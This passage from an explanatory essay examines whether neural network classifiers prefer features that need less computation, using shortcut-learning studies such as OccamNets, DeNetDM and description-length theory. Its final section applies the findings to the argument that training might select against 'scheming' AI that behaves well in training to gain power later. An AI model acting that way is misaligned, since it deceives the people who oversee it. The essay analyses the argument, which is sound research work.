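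SIFER and DEDIER measure a mixture of the first two quantities in the table, because the position and size of the head determine the number of blocks before the readout. Neither estimates description length or rank. A successful early head shows that something predictive is available after that many blocks, but not that the core feature needs more blocks.

### Every image uses every layer

On a 224 by 224 image, ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications, about a third of them before the end of stage 1. If the background is readable at that point, a network that stopped there could skip the other two-thirds. A standard classifier runs all its layers on every image, whether it shows a landbird over water or over land, and whichever feature decides the answer.

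The training loss doesn't reward stopping early either. It depends only on the final probabilities and the label, not on how many layers or operations the network uses. A network that computes its answer by the second block and copies it forward has the same loss as one that needs all eight blocks to reach the same probabilities.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, comes closest to penalizing computation. A ResNet block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged, so the penalty slightly favours such blocks. But the penalty depends on the size of the weights, and a block with zero weights still does the same multiplications.

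A preference for features available early must therefore come from the training process. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so a feature that is already easy to use in the current representation can lower the loss first. Once a network confidently classifies the aligned pictures by their backgrounds, those pictures contribute almost no gradient, and few pictures still push the network to learn the bird.

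Hermann and Lampinen ran an experiment that separates this explanation from saved computation. They trained a five-layer fully connected network on 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy, linear feature, and the other half carried a hard feature that requires an XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature matched only 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one. All five layers ran whichever feature the network used, so relying on the easy one reduced accuracy without saving computation.

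*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer. It defines simplicity by the number of input directions that affect the output. The test combines the part of one input that lies in a small set of directions with the rest of a second input. A network is biased by this definition if its output on the mixture matches its output on the first input, and if a separate model could still classify accurately from the directions the network ignores.

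They consider data in which one input coordinate separates the classes with a straight cut, while any number of others separate them only with a more complicated boundary. Under their assumptions, which include an infinitely wide network, training that converges and coordinates that are independent within each class, the trained network depends only on the straight-cut coordinate. This is because training ends at the classifier with the largest *margin* for a given total weight size, which is the one whose least confident correct answer is as confident as possible.

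The amount of computation is again fixed, since every candidate network has the same single hidden layer. The theorem doesn't cover Waterbirds, where the background points to the wrong label in 5% of the training pictures, but Morwani and colleagues report that networks trained on Waterbirds depend on a low-dimensional part of their input.

### A network that can stop early

Some networks can save computation on easy pictures by stopping early. *OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) attaches four exits to a ResNet-18, each with a small convolutional classifier. The shallowest exit is used only in training, where its loss gives more weight to pictures it already classifies easily. Each of the other three exits has a gate that estimates whether the exit's prediction is right, and a test picture leaves at the first exit whose gate scores at least 0.5. The training also includes a loss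 term that discourages the classifiers from using large regions of the picture.

Shrestha and colleagues reverse the usual account of simplicity. On a digit dataset with six shortcuts, including colour, texture and nearby letters, they treat digit shape as the simple hypothesis and the use of every available cue as the complex one. They count how many features a rule uses, whereas Tiwari and Shenoy consider how complex each feature is. A rule based on colour alone would be simple in both senses.

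The exits helped on two of the three datasets. On Biased MNIST, a digit dataset, accuracy rose from 36.8% with an ordinary ResNet-18 to 65.0% with the exits. On COCO-on-Places, which pastes objects onto scenes, it rose from 35.6% to 43.4%. On BAR it went from 51.3% to 52.6%, which is within the variation between runs. Keeping only the final exit reduced accuracy to 35.9% on Biased MNIST and 35.0% on COCO-on-Places.

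About 60% of the digit images left the network at the earliest usable exit, and 13% went through the full network. Half of the COCO-on-Places images and 56% of the BAR images went through the full network.

For one network trained on COCO-on-Places, Shrestha and colleagues also split the results by type of background. The last column of the table is a calculation from their figures for the exit's accuracy on all pictures.

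| Test backgrounds | Pictures leaving at the earliest usable exit | Accuracy on those pictures | The same exit's accuracy on pictures it passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired with the object as in training | 54.6% | 94.7% | 65% |
| Never seen in training | 13.1% | 58.9% | 51% |
| Seen in training, but not paired with that object | 39.4% | 27.5% | 48% |

The gate selected the pictures that the early exit classified well when the background was one the network had learned to pair with the object, but it selected those the exit classified worst when a familiar background appeared with the wrong object. In the second case, many pictures still exited early, and nearly three in four of those were misclassified. Unfamiliar backgrounds rarely triggered the gate. The most likely explanation is that a familiar background was enough to trigger an early exit.

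This is the best evidence that shortcuts are associated with less computation, and it fits the confident early mistakes that DEDIER uses, but it comes from a single run with 900 images in each test set. More depth also didn't help on images with mismatched backgrounds. If every image had left at the same exit, accuracy on them would have been 40.1%, 41.6% and 39.4% at the three usable exits, from shallowest to deepest. On matching backgrounds, accuracy rose with depth from 81.1% to 85.3%.

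The exit used only in training is close to an early readout, because Shrestha and colleagues stop its gradient from reaching the layers below, as Tiwari and Shenoy do. It scored 67.2% on matching backgrounds and 11.2% on mismatched ones, which is about chance for nine classes. But Shrestha and colleagues designed its loss to give extra weight to easy pictures, so the exit's position doesn't fully explain the low score on mismatched backgrounds.

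Even OccamNets aren't penalized for computation during training. Every training image passes through the whole network, the gates learn from whether an exit is correct, and no loss term depends on the number of layers used. OccamNets save computation through a rule for stopping early at test time. Stronger shortcuts also didn't always lead to earlier exits. When Shrestha and colleagues raised the strength of the shortcuts in the digit training set from 50% to 95%, the share of test digits leaving at the earliest usable exit fell from 67.3% to 53.6%.

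### Deeper networks and low-rank features

*DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) argues that deeper networks rely on shortcuts and shallower ones learn the core feature, the opposite of what one might expect if shortcuts took fewer layers than core features. The argument is based on rank, the number of independent directions a layer needs to represent a feature. Three numbers can specify the colour of a digit, but its shape needs many more.

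They argue that aligned pictures occupy no more directions than conflicting ones, because the shortcut hardly varies within a class when it always agrees with the label. They also argue that the number of directions a network can use shrinks with depth, so a feature that needs many directions is less likely to persist into the later layers.

As a simplified example, suppose each layer loses any given direction with 10% probability, and a feature is usable only if all its directions survive. A feature with three directions survives three layers 39% of the time and five layers 21% of the time. For a feature with six directions, the figures are 15% and 4%. The low-rank feature's advantage therefore grows with depth, from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 4.9.

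The theorem assumes that every feature predicts the label equally well, which isn't true of a background that fails on 5% of pictures. Its proof is also inconsistent. In one passage, a feature's chance of survival rises with its rank, but in a later passage, on which the conclusion depends, it falls. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could recover digit and colour from the layer just before the output in fully connected networks with three, four and five layers. They fitted and tested the classifiers on images where colour and digit were unrelated. Before training, both features were harder to recover from deeper networks, and the drop was steeper for digit than for colour. During early training, colour quickly became easy to recover at every depth they tracked, while digit was easier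 to recover from the three-layer network than from the five-layer one.

Their training method, DeNetDM, builds on this difference. It adds the features of a deep network and a shallow one, passes the sum to a shared linear classifier and trains both networks together. They then tested each network (branch) alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations, when 1% of training images were conflicting. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is the type of image damage, such as blur or snow, paired with each object class.

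| Dataset | Networks trained together | Branch | Conflicting images | Aligned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5 and 3 layers | 5 layers | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 5 and 3 layers | 3 layers | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 88.3 ± 2.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 5 and 5 layers | first | 44.9 ± 22.3 | 74.9 ± 12.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 5 and 5 layers | second | 17.3 ± 7.9 | 88.6 ± 9.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 and 3-layer network | ResNet-20 | 3.0 ± 1.3 | 99.3 ± 0.5 |
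| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 and 3-layer network | 3 layers | 38.5 ± 1.0 | 76.7 ± 2.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | two ResNet-20s | first | 19.5 ± 11.2 | 85.8 ± 8.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | two ResNet-20s | second | 24.4 ± 16.9 | 87.0 ± 11.0 |

The deeper branch consistently took the shortcut when the depths differed, but the result varied widely between runs when they were equal. Changing which branch had more parameters didn't change this pattern, so depth seems to matter more than size.

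The 1.9% overstates how strongly a deep network relies on colour when trained alone. In joint training, the deep branch doesn't need to learn digits because the shallow branch learns them. A network trained alone, with the same share of conflicting images, scored 50.3% on a test set with random colours. About nine in ten of those test images conflict, so it must have classified at least about 45% of the conflicting ones correctly.

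Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues also varied the depths of the two branches and report the accuracy of the debiased network, apparently on Colored MNIST.

| Shallow branch (layers) | Deep branch (layers) | Conflicting images, % | Aligned images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 72.2 | 98.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 80.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 87.4 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 91.2 | 94.6 |
| 6 | 7 | 80.4 | 96.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 69.6 | 93.8 |

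They conclude that a larger difference in depth separates the features better. The first four rows fit this, but the last two don't, since six and eight layers did worse than six and seven. The table has no standard deviations, so the exception could be noise. Their larger networks don't show a steady trend with depth either. After 200 training steps on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a linear classifier recovered the object from ResNet-8, ResNet-32 and ResNet-50 with 18.7%, 24.3% and 12.9% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance.

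The paper's related-work section describes the shallow model as capturing biases and the deep model as learning unbiased patterns. This is almost certainly a slip, because in the theorems, the training procedure and the results, the deep model captures the bias.

### Whether this conflicts with early readouts

SIFER and DEDIER look for shortcuts near the input, while in DeNetDM the shallow network keeps the core feature. However, SIFER and DEDIER read an early layer within a network, whereas DeNetDM compares whole networks of different depths and reads each just before its output. Both findings would hold if a shortcut were easy to read at every depth while the core feature became harder to read towards the output.

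The results conflict on where the core feature is easiest to read. In the one-epoch experiment of Tiwari and colleagues, linear classifiers made fewer mistakes on minority-group pictures at the final layer than at early ones, which suggests that the bird became more readable with depth. In the fully connected networks, the digit became less readable with depth.

The difference probably comes from the images and the starting weights. A linear classifier can already recognise most handwritten digits from raw pixels, so extra layers add little and can only lose information. Recognising a bird against varied scenery takes several layers, and the bird networks had probably already learned to do so on ImageNet. If so, depth both builds complex features and discards directions, and the task determines which effect is stronger. This would also explain why the best layer for the core feature is in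 the middle of some networks. Each dataset therefore has to be tested to see whether the core feature takes more layers than the shortcut.

### What untrained networks show

Tiwari and Shenoy rely on Hermann and Lampinen for the view that simple features are available early, but the classifiers in that study used only outputs available once all of the image network's convolutional layers had run. These were the last convolutional output and two later layers of AlexNet, and the last stage of ResNet-50 before and after averaging.

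The preference for features that are easy to decode before training therefore depends on how much training has to change the network, rather than on how much computation the features need. Colour was perfectly decodable from the top of an untrained ResNet-50, so a new output layer could use it without any change to the layers below. This explains why the network learns colour first, but it doesn't show whether colour was available after two blocks or only after sixteen.

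Some of the results fit DeNetDM better than SIFER. In the untrained AlexNet, every feature became harder to decode across the fully connected layers. In a second dataset, where small copies of one letter form the outline of a larger letter, a linear classifier recovered either letter with more than 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer, but with less accuracy from later layers.

The network's preference also changed during training in the binary-input experiment. The easy feature matched the label 65% of the time and the hard one 90%. Before training, a linear classifier could recover the easy feature about 75% of the time, but the hard one only at chance. The network learned the easy feature first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one. Initial decodability determines which feature the network learns first, and the difference in reliability helps determine whether it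 later shifts toward the other.

### Description length and the amount of data

The description-length account of Marty and colleagues predicts when the harder feature wins. They assume that a network behaves as if it chose the rule *p* that minimises

*L*(*p*) + *N* × (average extra bits per label under *p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule's description and *N* is the number of training examples.

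Suppose a background rule is right for 95% of pictures and a bird rule is always right. Encoding the labels takes 0.29 bits per picture with the background rule and none with the bird rule. If the bird rule takes 500 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 1,750 pictures. That number rises to about 6,200 if the background rule is right 99% of the time. If the background rule is always right, the bird rule never gives the shorter description.

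A figure like the 500 bits is hard to measure. *Two-part codes* like this one require choosing how precisely to write down each weight, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that this choice affects the trade-off. Marty and colleagues avoid the choice with *prequential coding*. They train networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicts the label, and measure each network's loss on the examples that come next. They estimate the rule's length as the total of these losses minus the loss the final network would incur. A rule is therefore "short" if a network learns it from few examples, regardless of how many layers or operations it takes to compute.

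They tested the theory on digits with two added cues, a colour and a watermark drawn from a set of random patterns. Across configurations, the training-set size at which the theory predicts a switch between features correlated at 0.976 with the size at which networks did switch. When the colour was less reliable, networks switched to digit shape at a smaller training-set size, as the theory predicts. The agreement is partly built in, because the complexity of each feature is estimated from the learning curves of similar networks. But those curves are measured on each feature alone, so using them to predict which of two features a network will use is still a real test.

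More data didn't always help. The watermark predicted the label very well but took many examples to learn, so as the training data grew, networks relied first on colour, then on digit shape, and finally on the watermark, which fails in new settings. With less data, a bias towards simple rules protected them from the watermark. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a single feature, whereas real networks blend features, and Marty and colleagues found that reliance shifted gradually from one feature to another around the predicted point.

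The same arithmetic may explain the XOR experiment, which used only 256 training examples. Encoding each label takes 0.25 more bits with a rule that is right 80% of the time than with one that is right 90% of the time, or about 65 more bits over 256 examples. If the XOR rule takes more than 65 extra bits to describe, the theory predicts the preference that Hermann and Lampinen observed. It also predicts that the preference would reverse with enough data, which they didn't test.

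Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already encodes part of a complex feature's description, so it needs fewer new examples to use that feature. A network pretrained on ImageNet may have learned most of what it needs to recognise birds before it is trained on Waterbirds.

### Selection against extra reasoning

A similar question about computation comes up in arguments about more capable AI systems. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines whether a system might behave well in training only as a means of gaining power later. One argument against this is that such a system would have to do extra reasoning, for example about whether it is in training and how good behaviour serves its plan. A system that only aims to do the task can skip that reasoning. If training favours systems that use their computation efficiently, it may select against the extra reasoning.

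The classifier results show that training can favour easily learned features so strongly that accuracy falls, as in the XOR experiment, but they give no evidence that training selects for less computation. A language model, like a standard classifier, usually runs every layer for each word it produces, so reasoning that fits within those layers adds no computation and is a disadvantage only if it displaces something useful. The rank argument in DeNetDM describes one way that could happen, with features competing for a limited number of directions, but the evidence for it comes from coloured digits and damaged photographs.

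A system that writes out its reasoning before it answers differs from these classifiers because the reasoning can vary in length, and developers can penalise that length. OccamNets are the closest case among the classifiers, since their depth varies by picture, but they were not trained with such a penalty.

The choices also differ in whether more data can settle them. A background rule and a bird rule give different answers on conflicting pictures, so their training losses differ, and more data favours the bird rule. A system that schemes and one that doesn't would, by assumption, behave alike in training. The term that grows with *N* in the formula of Marty and colleagues would then be equal for both, and the shorter description would be favoured however much data there was.

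A program with a short description can take a long time to run. Finding the shortest route through twenty cities by trying every order takes a few lines of code but a very long time to run, and a faster program is usually longer. Evidence that networks favour short descriptions therefore doesn't show that they favour quick computation.

The preference also harmed the classifiers, because on Waterbirds the unintended rule was easier to learn. Carlsmith's argument requires the honest option to take less computation, and whether it does depends on what the system has to learn to do the task as intended.
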